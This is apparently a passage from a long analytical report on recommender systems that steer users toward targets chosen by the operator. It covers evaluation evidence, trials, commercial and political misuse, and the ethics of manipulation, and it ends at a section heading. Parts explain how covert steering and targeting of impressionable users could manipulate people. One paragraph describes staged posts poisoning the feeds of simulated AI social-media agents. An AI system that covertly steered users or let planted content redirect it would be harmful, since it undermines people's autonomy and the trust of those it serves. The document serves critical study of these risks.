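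Even a perfectly accurate next-item model predicts only what tends to follow a history, whereas an operator needs to know what a recommendation would cause. Suppose 200 of 1,000 viewers love romances. Of these, 80 percent watch *Titanic* and 50 percent watch *The Notebook*, and watching one film has no effect on whether they watch the other. Among the remaining 800 viewers, the figures are 20 and 5 percent. Then 320 people watch *Titanic*, and 27.5 percent of them watch *The Notebook*, compared with 7.6 percent of the other 680. A model trained on these histories would correctly predict that *The Notebook* is more likely after *Titanic*, with an interest gain of 1.28. Yet getting all 1,000 people to watch *Titanic* would not increase the number who watch *The Notebook*.

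Real simulators make a smaller error than this because they also receive the rest of the user's history. If that history already shows whether the user loves romances, adding *Titanic* changes the prediction less. The error disappears only if the history contains everything that influences both choices, and it rarely includes the user's mood, their friends or what the website was promoting that week.

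### The same paths under four simulators

Researchers can at least score a path with a simulator that wasn't used to produce it. Hou and colleagues trained ProRL with SASRec as the simulator, then scored its paths with three others. The table gives the interest gains for ProRL and for LLM-IPP, the language-model planner, which needed no training and so could not have adapted to any of the four simulators.

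| Data and method | SASRec | GRU4Rec | BERT4Rec | LightSANs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, ProRL | 2.85 | 2.46 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| Films, LLM-IPP | 2.47 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.56 |
| Games, ProRL | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 1.37 |
| Games, LLM-IPP | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.45 | 0.99 |
| Books, ProRL | 2.98 | 1.77 | 2.74 | 2.89 |
| Books, LLM-IPP | 1.67 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 1.58 |

ProRL's gains are positive everywhere, but their size depends little on the simulator for films and heavily on it for games. For games, the probability of the target typically grew by a factor of 3.1 with SASRec, 1.2 with GRU4Rec, 1.5 with BERT4Rec and 3.9 with LightSANs. Of the three unfamiliar simulators, GRU4Rec and BERT4Rec give a smaller gain than SASRec, and LightSANs gives a larger one.

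The results for LLM-IPP suggest that ProRL's scores reflect differences in how the simulators predict people's reactions, rather than just exploitation of SASRec. If ProRL had only learned to exploit SASRec, its scores should fall under every other simulator. LLM-IPP's paths for games lowered the target's probability by about 36 percent under BERT4Rec but raised it by a factor of 2.7 under LightSANs. The simulators also produce different ranks. On films, LLM-IPP's paths raised the target by 663 places under SASRec and by 85 under BERT4Rec.

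ProRL's consistent lead shows that its success isn't confined to SASRec, the simulator it was trained on. Hou and colleagues conclude from this lead that ProRL learned general principles of guidance, but part of its advantage was probably specific to SASRec. On films, its lead in interest gain over the next best method fell from 0.36 under SASRec to 0.09 under GRU4Rec and 0.05 under BERT4Rec. All four simulators also learned from the histories of the same users, so any chance patterns in the order of those histories affect all of them. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that a recommendation has the predicted effect.

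*Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, describes a weak or missing correlation between results on old data and results with live users as an open challenge for ordinary recommenders too. Steering is probably harder to test on old data, because it is meant to lead people to items they would not have reached on their own.

### A small trial with real listeners

Published trials of gradual paths on real people seem to be rare. The closest to the central idea is a music experiment by Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology and the music video platform XITE, reported in *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*. Participants each picked 20 songs they enjoyed and an unfamiliar genre they wanted to explore, then received 120 recommended songs in six steps of 20, at their own pace, within 14 days.

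The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the recommender. The "big step" version jumped straight to the chosen genre and stayed there. The passive version moved toward it gradually along randomly selected paths. The active version also moved gradually, but used people's likes and dislikes to choose between paths.

The researchers built the paths by linking every song to its ten most similar neighbours and searching for short routes from songs typical of the user's taste to songs typical of the genre. The active version uses a Beta distribution to estimate how much the user will enjoy each path. The distribution's average is α ÷ (α + β), and both parameters start at 1, so the average starts at 0.5. A like adds 1 to α, which raises the average to 0.67, and a dislike adds 1 to β. The system also updates other paths in proportion to how similar their songs are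 to the rated one. If another path's song has a similarity of 0.8 to a liked song, that path's α rises to 1.8 and its average to 0.64. At every step, the system draws a random value from each distribution and recommends songs from the 20 paths with the highest values, so it can still recommend paths that have had little feedback.

| | Big step | Gradual, passive | Gradual, active |
|---|---|---|---|
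| Participants who finished | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Songs liked, out of 120 | 14.3 | 42.3 | 47.7 |
| Share of target-genre songs liked | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Helpfulness, out of 7 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 6.10 |
| Final affinity for the genre, out of 7 | 1.94 | 4.58 | 5.19 |

The two gradual groups together had a final affinity of 4.87, almost three points above the big-step group. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.1 percent of the time. The differences between the active and passive versions were too small to distinguish from chance with so few people in each group.

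The total number of likes is a poor measure because the gradual groups began with songs close to their existing tastes. The share of target-genre songs that people liked is fairer, but it still compares listeners who heard that genre for the whole study with listeners who reached it near the end. Affinity is also ambiguous because it started higher in the big-step group but soon fell, while it rose steadily in the gradual groups. The final gap therefore combines a loss in one group with a gain in the others. A group given ordinary recommendations would have helped to separate the two.

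The fall in the big-step group also bears on the simulations. Under Bi and colleagues' drift equation, playing someone too much of a genre can never put them off it. Dean and Morgenstern's equation fits the result better because it allows for repulsion. Six listeners are too few to decide between the two theories, but this is one of the few cases where the theories can be checked against data about a path.

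Nine of the 30 participants dropped out. Some participants were employees of the platform and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Nonnemaker and colleagues measured affinity after each step but not weeks later. Most importantly, the listeners chose the target genre themselves, so the trial supports the claim that a gradual route helps people who want to reach a genre. It doesn't test whether an operator can lead people to a genre they didn't choose and don't know about.

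### From exposure to choice

Other experiments with people test individual steps that steering depends on. The easiest to demonstrate is that how options are presented affects what people pick. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) describe a single-session experiment of their own in which people could choose a music genre to explore. People tended to choose a genre close to their current taste, but listing more distant genres first led them to choose more distant ones. Listeners with more musical experience were less sensitive to the order, which is some evidence for the idea behind impressionability, that people differ in how easily a system can influence them.

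Their 2022 study followed more than 300 people over six weeks and four sessions. The system ranked songs by a weighted sum:

score = w × fit with the user's taste + (1 − w) × how typical the song is of the genre

Users received a first playlist with w randomly set to either 0.8, which favoured their existing taste, or 0.2, which favoured typical songs of the genre. From the second session on, they could set w themselves with a slider. The first playlist still influenced their setting a week later, but the influence faded in later sessions as people explored in different directions.

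People may also choose something more often without liking it more. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, sent short mixes of electronic music to 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who were not regular listeners to the genre. Half heard 20 different styles and half heard only trance. After each mix, participants could open a playlist with the full tracks, but they received no extra pay for doing so. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened the playlist, compared with nine in the trance group. The varied group seemed to like the music slightly less, but that difference may be due to chance. A recommender that counted opened playlists as acceptance would favour the varied mixes, whereas one that used ratings might favour trance.

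Ratings are also an imperfect measure of taste. Porcaro and colleagues cite research by Adomavicius and colleagues on how recommendations can manipulate consumers' preference ratings. If a system tells someone they will love a song and they then rate it highly, the rating may partly reflect the prediction. A steering system that shows users its predictions could therefore appear to change their tastes when it has only changed what they report.

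### From exposure to lasting taste

Porcaro and colleagues' study is more useful for judging whether taste changes last, because it continued after the recommendations stopped. For the first four weeks, participants only filled in a questionnaire and listened as usual. For the next four, they received a three-minute mix every weekday. For the last four, they again received no recommendations. The researchers measured openness on a scale from 0 (unwilling to listen to even an hour of electronic music a month) to 5 (willing to listen to an hour every day).

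Openness was slightly higher at the end of the exposure than at the start of the study (p = 0.05), although the median remained 4. A month later, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). Porcaro and colleagues infer that exposure strongly affects openness but the effect decays quickly. That is plausible, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the effect was gone. Over the twelve weeks, the share of people with a score of at least 3 rose from 73 to 86 percent in the varied group and from 76 to 82 percent in the trance group.

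At the end, participants also rated how open they had been before, during and after the study. On a five-point scale, they put their earlier openness at 2.94 and their present openness at 3.48. They remembered a clearer and more lasting change than the repeated measurements showed, which is a reason to be careful with studies that ask people only once whether a recommender has changed them.

Everyone in the study heard electronic music, so there was no control group to show the effect of answering six rounds of questionnaires alone. The exposure was also small. Twenty mixes of three minutes add up to one hour, while the participants whose listening the researchers could track played about 1,480 tracks over the twelve weeks, or roughly 74 hours at three minutes each. The study also had no planned path from a person's own taste to the genre, so a steering recommender might achieve more.

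Liang and Willemsen looked at listening behaviour rather than questionnaire answers. Over the six weeks, the top tracks in users' Spotify profiles moved somewhat closer to the genre they had chosen to explore. A steering recommender is supposed to produce this kind of change, and it happened outside the tool. But everyone used the tool, so the study can't show what people curious enough to pick a new genre would have done without it. The tool also saved its playlists to users' Spotify accounts. Playing them could change a user's top tracks and lead Spotify's own recommender to suggest more of the genre. To avoid influencing Spotify's recommender, Porcaro and colleagues put their optional playlists on YouTube.

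Luo and colleagues studied the sleep-reminder campaign in a sample of 200,000 users, half of them from the group for which the platform boosted the celebrity videos. The platform stopped the boost for each user once a reminder had appeared, so nobody received more than one boosted video. The average user is served about 400 videos a day. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the boosted group than in the control group. Total use in the boosted group stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks.

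Only 18.5 percent of the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. If the extra people who saw one account for the whole difference in late-night use during the campaign, their late-night use nearly doubled. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for such a small intervention. Two checks make a simple error less likely. Users in the boosted group who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. behaved like the control group, and the campaign had no effect on livestream viewing, which the boosted feed didn't include.

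The recommender also changed what it showed people, so the two-month effect doesn't show that one video is enough to change their tastes. After the campaign, the feeds of the boosted group contained relatively more videos about games (3.9 percent), astrology (3.0 percent) and anime (2.5 percent), and fewer about books (2.4 percent). The share of celebrity entertainment, the category that the campaign promoted, rose by only 0.6 percent. Luo and colleagues point out that the categories that gained tended to be popular with fans of celebrity content, but the changes could also have occurred because people watch different things at three in the morning.

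Users also played a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category. The recommender may have become better at choosing videos for them, or they may have wanted to watch more. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender's learning was the main cause, but the recommender and its users could both change during the experiment, so it can't isolate a change in taste. The campaign also failed to get people to go to bed.

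### From exposure to belief

The evidence on political opinions is mixed. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) contrasts two large experiments. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw in their feeds, but found no measurable change in several political attitudes over three months. Gauthier and colleagues later compared X's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that the ranked feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions.

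Simulations of polarising recommenders assume that what people see changes what they believe, and both experiments test this in real feeds. Neither used a system that chose content to move each person toward a target opinion. They also compare one way of ranking posts with another, and changing the ranking affects more than which opinions people encounter. Luo and colleagues note that experiments which replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, or had people leave Facebook altogether, reduced use by roughly 20 to 50 percent. When someone sees different posts and also spends less time on the platform, the two changes could affect their opinions in opposite directions.

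Clementson thinks the two results suggest that persuasion varies between platforms, populations and moments. He also describes an effect that neither experiment set out to measure. When ranking favors certain messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts changes for everyone. An experiment that gives some users a different feed can't easily detect this, because both groups' feeds draw on the same supply. An operator who consistently promoted one opinion could therefore influence users in ways that comparing individual users would miss.

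### What a null result can rule out

In the study by Guess and colleagues, changing much of what people saw for three months left their attitudes about where they were. This counts against the claim that a ranked feed automatically remakes its users' politics. Anyone who expects a few well-placed recommendations to change people's politics has to explain why they would be so much more effective. But the result applies to the change the researchers made, and a system optimised for each user is a different treatment.

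In Bi and colleagues' simulation, the artificial users were designed to be easy to influence. Even so, random recommendations hardly raised their interest in the target, while the steering method raised it about 30 times as much. A researcher who tested only random recommendations on these users might well conclude that recommendations don't change people, which would be correct about random recommendations but badly wrong about steering.

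An average can also hide effects that a personalised system could exploit. Suppose an article about a new tax raises support for the tax by two points among half of its readers and lowers it by two points among the other half. In an experiment that shows everyone the article, the average change is zero. A system that learned to tell the two groups apart could show the article only to the first group and raise their support by two points. It is unknown whether real systems can learn this. Clicks may reveal little about who is persuadable, and the system would have to infer small changes in opinion that it never observes.

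A study's size also limits the effects it can detect. Porcaro and colleagues calculated that they needed 100 participants for a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between their two groups, conventionally half a standard deviation. A steering system might be worth running for a much smaller effect. If it moved a million people by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a study of that size would almost certainly miss the effect, but the operator might detect it.

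The effect of duration is harder to predict, because the effects of a long campaign could add up or wear off. If each week moved people by the same small amount, a year of steering would do far more than a three-month experiment suggests. If people returned to their old tastes or remained attached to their original views, as in the theories of adaptation and of stubborn opinions, most of the change might happen in the first few weeks. The same uncertainty applies to positive results. The listeners in Nonnemaker and colleagues' trial might have come to love their new genre after a year, or gone back to their old playlists within a week.

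### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing trial would have to distinguish the path's effects from changes that would have happened anyway, and changes in people from changes in the recommender. Music would be a sensible domain to start with, since songs are short and a new musical taste is unlikely to harm anyone. Participants would consent to a system that might try to shift their tastes, but they wouldn't know in which direction. If they chose or knew the target, as in the existing music studies, the trial would instead measure how well the system helps people reach their own goals.

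The researchers could draw two genres at random for each person, say bossa nova and bluegrass, and toss a coin to decide which one becomes the target. At the end, they would compare the person's interest in the two. Anything that affects both genres equally, such as becoming more open to new music or growing tired of questionnaires, would cancel out. (If steering toward bossa nova also made people like bluegrass, the comparison would understate the effect, so some participants should get only ordinary recommendations.)

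Some participants would receive the full path to the target. Others would hear the same number of songs from the target genre without any preparation, which is closer to advertising. If both groups did equally well, the operator wouldn't need a path. A third group would hear the songs from its paths in random order, to test whether order matters, as all the methods in the earlier sections assume. Some people could also receive paths planned for somebody else, to test whether personalisation adds anything.

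Before the first song, the researchers would record the interest gain that each simulator predicts for each person. Afterwards, they could fit a line to the results:

observed gain = a + b × predicted gain

Both gains must be measured on the same scale, such as the change in log probability for groups of people with similar predictions. If the simulator is accurate, a is close to 0 and b is close to 1. If b is close to 0, the simulator's predictions can't be used to tell which people the path will influence, even if the path works on average. The same data would show which simulator is most accurate when several disagree.

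A fair final test would take place away from the recommender. Participants might choose an album to keep from a list of 50, one of which is from the target genre, with no predicted ratings shown. If they had no preference, about 2 percent would choose that album. The two simulators' predictions differ too much to determine how large the trial should be. If steering multiplied the 2 percent by 3.1, the factor that SASRec predicted for ProRL on games, the share would rise to about 6 percent, and the trial would need roughly 360 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With GRU4Rec's factor of 1.2, the share would rise only to 2.4 percent, and the trial would need about 17,000 people per group.

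To find out whether a taste lasts, the researchers would repeat the choice with new albums after one month, three months and six months. In the meantime, the platform must not use data from the trial to select what participants hear. Otherwise it might keep playing bossa nova to those who clicked on it, as may have happened with the celebrity videos, and the effect of continued exposure would look like a lasting taste. The simplest solution is to give everyone recommendations from a copy of the system frozen before the trial began.

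The analysis should include everyone who started a path, because otherwise a path that drives away half its listeners and delights the rest would look like a success. People who leave the service may still be willing to take the album test, especially if they are offered a small payment.

A large platform could easily find enough participants. The platform that ran the sleep-reminder campaign assigned 10 percent of its registered users to the boosted group. A long follow-up would be unusual, since companies typically run live tests for only weeks, according to *Recommender Systems*.

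## How a steering objective can be misused

An operator with a motive for steering people may not wait for a convincing trial. Misuse takes no extra engineering because the operator can change the target at any time. Engineers can therefore build the system without knowing what target a sales department or a government will later enter.

Users are also unlikely to notice the steering. ITMPRec only reorders the ten items that an ordinary recommender ranks highest, so the ordinary system might have shown Eric any of the same items. Someone who reviewed one of these recommendations would find nothing wrong with it.

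Estimates of impressionability make misuse even easier, because the operator can use them to choose whom to target. In Chen and colleagues' simulation on KuaiRec, an operator with a sales quota would get more than twice as many successes per path from the most receptive tenth of users as from the least receptive tenth. The estimates don't show why someone is receptive, so a person who can't sleep and watches whatever comes up at three in the morning could score as high as a curious film student.

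### Commercial targets

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) takes independent advice as its benchmark and lists fifteen other objectives that can lead a platform to recommend something different.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate value | Earning from other sellers' transactions, selling the platform's own offers, extracting more money from users, sponsored recommendations, creating advertising space, learning preferences |
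| Future value | Engagement and retention, shaping perceptions, steering demand for operational reasons, making users depend on the platform's other services, preserving its position as a gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties, ideological and social influence, welfare and public interest, platform integrity and safety |

Not everything on the list is misuse. For example, the bedtime videos that Luo and colleagues studied would come under welfare and public interest. Most of the objectives don't require a path, because the operator can move an item up the ranking instead. A path becomes attractive when users would ignore the item even at the top of the page, as with the streaming service's new jazz catalogue.

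A second paper, Franck and Peitz's *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), describes how such objectives could harm competition and consumers. In foreclosure, the platform diverts demand from suppliers that compete with the offer it favours, or makes it harder for users and sellers to find each other elsewhere. It might, for example, give less visibility to a hotel that offers a lower price on its own website. Rival sellers are harmed first, and customers may later face higher prices or less choice. In exploitation, the platform uses its control to extract more money from the people and businesses that already depend on it. It can steer users toward offers that earn it more, or weaken the unpaid recommendations so that sellers have to buy visibility.

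Franck and Peitz use a simple scoring rule to show how a platform can weigh the user's interest:

score = value of the offer to the user − α × price

The platform ranks offers by their value to the user minus their price when α is 1, and by value alone when α is 0. Suppose an online shop sells an independent brand's speaker for €40 and its own for €51. A customer values the first at €50 and the second at €52, so they would gain €10 from buying the first but only €1 from the second. The shop recommends the independent speaker when α is 1 and its own speaker when α is 0.

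The rule takes the customer's tastes as given, but a steering recommender changes them. If a series of recommendations raised the shop's own speaker's value to the customer from €52 to €62, the customer would gain €11 from buying it. A rule with α at 1 would then also select that speaker, so comparing the final recommendation with the customer's present tastes would reveal no bias. Whether the customer is better off depends on whether the extra €10 of value is lasting enjoyment or just a brief effect of having seen the speaker often.

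Steering can also harm customers who aren't steered. If sellers learn that a low price no longer brings visibility, they have less reason to offer one, and everybody pays more. Franck and Peitz therefore distinguish two ways to estimate what would have happened under a different recommendation rule. One holds prices and the range of sellers fixed, and the other lets both adjust. The same practice can be helpful by one estimate and harmful by the other.

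A platform might limit its misleading recommendations because customers who feel misled will start to check them. Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, model this restraint and find that making checks easier can backfire. Suppose a product suits customers on 50 of 100 occasions, and the platform earns a commission on every sale. Half of the customers never check. The others start checking once the platform recommends the product on more than 30 of the 50 unsuitable occasions. If the platform stops at 30, it makes 30 bad sales per customer. If it recommends the product on all 50, it deceives only the half who never check and averages 25 bad sales per customer, so it stops at 30.

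Now a new tool makes checking easier, and careful customers start checking at 20 false recommendations. If the platform stopped at 20, it would make only 20 bad sales per customer, so it does better by recommending the product every time. False recommendations rise from 30 to 50, and the harm falls on the people who never check. Gao and Ma prove that this can happen only if the platform can commit to a policy in advance, and only with certain mixtures of customers, such as sophisticated and naive ones. A platform that could tell the two groups apart wouldn't face this choice, because it could make false recommendations only to the people who don't check.

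Subscription services may have reason to favour particular items even though they often pay a fixed fee for a film no matter how many people watch it. Jeon and Drugov (2026), in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, show that biased recommendations can strengthen a service's position in its next negotiation with a film supplier, which is a reason to favour its own productions. But the service also benefits when subscribers expect more from it, which is a reason to favour whichever content seemed better at the outset, even if another company made it. The theory therefore doesn't always predict that a service will favour its own products, a practice called self-preferencing. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, identify conditions under which even a monopolist selling only its own product benefits from making personalised recommendations that reduce overall welfare.

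### Commercial promotion in practice

The known commercial cases are much simpler than steering. For example, in Spotify's Discovery Mode, announced in 2020, artists and labels pick songs for the service to promote in certain personalised listening sessions, and accept a lower royalty for the resulting streams. Spotify boosts the chance that its software selects those songs, but it doesn't prepare listeners for them with a series of other songs. If every musician joined, none would gain an advantage and all would earn less per promoted stream.

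In the best-known ruling on self-preferencing in online shopping, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for giving its own price-comparison service a better position in search results than its rivals' services. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. In 2022, Amazon promised the Commission that it would treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer on a product page. The Commission had been concerned that Amazon favoured its own retail business and sellers who used its delivery services, but it closed the case without finding an infringement. Both cases concerned positions on a page, not a planned sequence. Pires et al. (2025) explain in *Recommender systems and competitive harm* that self-preferencing can harm consumers by keeping them unaware of better or cheaper offers.

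TikTok employees could choose individual videos to promote, a practice the company called "heating". Forbes revealed the practice in *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023). The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, later confirmed it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), writing that promotion serves TikTok's "commercial or other goals". TikTok told the court that a human reviews each video before the company promotes it.

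The size of the practice is less clear. According to an internal document that Futurism quoted from the Forbes report, heated videos made up 1 to 2 percent of total daily views. But in eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven* (2023), TikTok's spokesperson said promoted content made up about 0.002 percent of the videos in users' main feeds. Both can be true if the first figure counts views and the second counts videos. If they also cover the same videos, heated videos' share of views was 500 to 1,000 times their share of videos.

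Heating is also a form of boosting. Employees chose the target in advance, as in a steering recommender, but nothing in these accounts suggests that TikTok planned a series of other videos to make people want the promoted one. Heating harmed users, who couldn't distinguish a heated video from one that had spread on its own, and creators whose videos lost views to heated ones. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that the platform "can decide winners and losers to some degree".

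### Political targets

When the target is an opinion, the operator may accept a financial loss to reach it, as Sparr's simulation suggested. The harm also extends to people who don't receive the recommendations, since an election result affects everyone. In a race with a million voters and a margin of 10,000 votes, 5,001 people (about half a percent of voters) switching from one candidate to the other would change the winner. An operator with good estimates of impressionability could concentrate on undecided voters. It is uncertain whether recommendations can change enough votes, because the experiments with real feeds had mixed results.

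The owner of a platform is in the best position to set such a target. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* describes how one owner promoted his own posts, based on interviews and internal documents. In February 2023, Elon Musk's post about the Super Bowl received about 9 million views on Twitter, now X, compared with nearly 29 million for President Biden's. Musk demanded an explanation, and his deputies told engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it, changing the software to multiply the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempt them from the filters that stop one account from flooding the feed. By one internal estimate, more than 90 percent of his followers then saw his posts. The company later reduced the multiplier.

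The boost to Musk's posts was crude. The multiplier was the same for every user, whether or not they liked him, and the system didn't first show them other posts to make them more receptive to his. It was also obvious, because people opened the app on Monday to find a dozen or more of his posts and replies. A steering recommender could have spread the same number of posts over several weeks and started with subjects on which each user already agreed with him. Users would then have seen much less to complain about.

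French authorities are investigating whether X has manipulated its algorithm. *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (Morales, 2026) reports that the inquiry began in early 2025 after complaints from members of parliament, and that investigators searched the company's French offices in February 2026. *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in May the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk and several of his companies under formal investigation. The allegations include abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data, along with unrelated ones about sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. Musk has called the investigation politically motivated.

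Officials have also made the accusation outside court. In a book, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, calls for Musk's formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, 2026). In October, France's foreign minister accused Musk of exploiting X's power to amplify political content (Daily Sabah, *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling*, 2026). These are allegations, and none of the reports describes a planned sequence of posts that leads individual users toward an opinion. A court could find that X boosted certain posts without finding that it steered anyone in the sense used in earlier sections.

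A government can also set the target by pressuring an operator. The US government feared that China would do this with TikTok, which had about 170 million monthly users in the United States. It argued before the D.C. Circuit that TikTok would try to comply if Beijing asked it to manipulate content for propaganda. The court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a ban. Eric Goldman's blog post *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway* calls such intervention by China speculative and warns against giving up free speech today to prevent a possible future harm. The case concerned what a government might do, so it is not evidence that any government has used a steering recommender.

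A political campaign could, as a third party, buy or otherwise obtain the operator's help. Franck and Peitz call this persuasion on behalf of others. It resembles political advertising, except that an advertisement usually names its sponsor, while most items on a recommendation path could come from people who have never heard of the campaign. A voter might receive ten genuine posts about crime from ten unconnected people, in an order chosen to make an eleventh post more convincing.

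An operator that boosts the same post for everyone acts much like an editor who puts a story on the front page. The comparison works less well when the operator steers each user along a personal path. Some people see nothing wrong with an owner choosing what to promote, since newspaper owners have always done so. Tech Policy Press' *What the Supreme Court Got Right in the TikTok Decision* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch making this point when the case reached the Court: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He added that journalists and publishers routinely make such decisions without much transparency. But all readers of a newspaper get the same front page, so rivals and critics can read it and object, whereas a personal path appears only in one user's feed, and even that user sees it one item at a time.

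### When outsiders set the target

Merchants, political groups and others can make a recommender serve their own target without the operator's consent, by planting accounts or content. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that fake accounts equal to 0.05 percent of a platform's users could noticeably promote a chosen item on public benchmark data, whereas earlier attacks typically needed at least 1 percent. The effect was still small, since in one test at that level the item appeared in the top 20 recommendations of 0.38 percent of users, and the researchers didn't test the attack against all the defences of a real platform. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) studied an attack closer to steering in the sense of a planned sequence. It simulated AI agents that manage people's social media accounts, and found that an outsider's posts, prepared in stages, could gradually shift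 an agent's feed toward the outsider's content. Such attacks harm users and honest sellers, and make the operator's recommendations less trustworthy. Even an operator with good intentions can't guarantee that its system will serve only the targets it has chosen.

### Steering for the user's own good

Researchers often defend steering as a way to widen narrow tastes, and they have a good case. People can't ask for music they have never heard of, and a feed that repeats what they already like won't introduce them to it. Many tastes that people value, such as those for opera or strong cheese, take time to develop. A sudden change can put people off, as seemed to happen to the listeners in Nonnemaker and colleagues' trial who went straight to an unfamiliar genre. Teachers also choose material for students who can't yet judge its value, and most students don't object.

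But moving someone's taste doesn't necessarily widen it. In the earlier example of Bi and colleagues' method, a user started at (1, 0) and reached (0.81, 0.48) after five bridging items. The user's tastes had broadened to include some interest in both kinds of item. If the user then accepted ten items like the target, under the same 80/20 rule, the coordinates would be about (0.09, 0.94), again showing one strong interest and almost nothing else. Interest gain would keep rising throughout, because it measures only interest in the target. Real people can acquire a new interest without losing an old one, but this reward doesn't train a system to preserve the old one.

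Steering can also make people more alike. If a platform steers a million viewers with different tastes toward the same film, each may discover something new while the audience becomes less varied. An operator who sincerely wanted to widen tastes would measure both the range of each person's interests and the differences between people, and choose different targets for different users.

A more fundamental objection is that growth toward a target the platform has chosen isn't the user's own growth. If Eric decides to learn about romantic films, he can judge his progress, change direction or give up. If the operator has chosen *The Notebook* as the target without telling him, Eric can still turn down individual films, but only the operator can deliberately assess, change or abandon the plan.

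Even if Eric is grateful later, his approval is weak evidence that the steering was justified, because he would be judging the result by the tastes that the system gave him. A path to a game designed to make players spend money could also end with a satisfied player, though the satisfaction may not last once he sees how much he has spent. Eric's approval would be stronger evidence if he still approved after learning how he had come to like romances, and if he had known beforehand that he might be steered this way.

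Defenders of steering can reply, largely correctly, that every recommender influences taste, so users never had untouched preferences to protect. In November 2026, the European Commission announced a provisional finding against TikTok over a "rabbit hole effect" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*), in which the feed shows people more harmful content as they interact with it, according to Telecompaper's *EU says TikTok feeds failing to protect users' mental health*. This can happen without anyone choosing a target. An operator who refuses to steer but rewards clicks may leave users with worse tastes than one who steers them toward good documentaries.

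The reply shows that influence alone can't be what is wrong with steering, but not that all influence is equally acceptable. Suppose Eric turns down several romances in a row. An ordinary recommender that learns from refusals would lower its estimate of his interest in romances and show him something else, so his refusals would help decide where he ends up. A steering recommender would use them only to find a better route to its target, *The Notebook*. This difference would disappear if the user chose the target or could cancel it, as a student can leave a course.

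The defence therefore supports a narrower practice than researchers usually describe. A platform could offer Eric a choice of unfamiliar genres and then plan a gradual path to the one he picked. It could also use a recommender like *SPARC*, which broadens what people watch without any target. An operator who rejected both options and insisted on a secret target would need a reason other than the user's growth, such as commercial gain.

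### When steering becomes manipulation

Influence is too broad a standard for deciding which steering is wrong, but philosophers have proposed narrower ones. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in their decision-making. They think its deepest harm is to autonomy, people's ability to act for reasons they recognise as their own, so manipulation can be wrong even when the victim loses no money.

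Under this definition, it matters what the operator hides. Eric knows that a computer chooses the films on his screen, but not that the operator has already chosen a film they should lead him to. One way to test for covertness is to imagine a message above each recommendation: "We're showing you this because we'd like you to watch *The Notebook* eventually." If an operator would expect the message to make the path fail, the path depends on concealment. Listeners who chose their own target genre would learn nothing new from such a message.

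The other condition is harder to apply, because being easy to influence isn't always a vulnerability. Someone who enjoys unfamiliar music has high openness, but there is nothing wrong with their judgement. However, mere exposure can make people like a product whatever its merits, and an operator who relies on this effect bypasses their judgement instead of appealing to it. So does an operator who selects users because they are tired or lonely, or because they never check what a platform tells them.

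Steering Eric toward *The Notebook* without telling him is a borderline case, because he watches each film and can still decide whether he likes it, and four good films are a fair reason to try a fifth. Steering someone toward a political opinion without telling them is usually worse. If Sparr's polarising agent led a moderate user step by step to extreme content, the user might end up accepting it without having encountered a better argument for it. The agent's success would then depend on the order of the material and on the user not knowing the reason for that order.

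One objection to the definition is that manipulation can be open. People often know they are being guilt-tripped and give in anyway. A sales agent's warning about low stock may similarly work on a hesitant customer who recognises the tactic. Telling users about a target would therefore remove the concealment without making every path to it acceptable.

Steering does not always involve harm and manipulation together. The multiplier for Musk's posts was easy to notice and did not target anyone's particular weakness, so it fits the definition of manipulation poorly, but it still displaced posts that people would rather have seen. A platform might also secretly steer sleepless users toward calmer videos until they put their phones away. This would probably benefit them, but it would still be manipulative because the platform would have selected them for their tiredness and hidden its aim. It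 could avoid the problem by first asking whether they wanted help getting to sleep.

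## Limiting and detecting steering

Asking sleepless users for permission and changing the recommender's objective both depend on the operator's goodwill, though researchers have worked out the second kind of limit in more detail than any other technical one. Feed controls give users some influence over what they see, but only audits and laws can detect or limit steering by an operator determined to do it.

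### Penalising changes in preference

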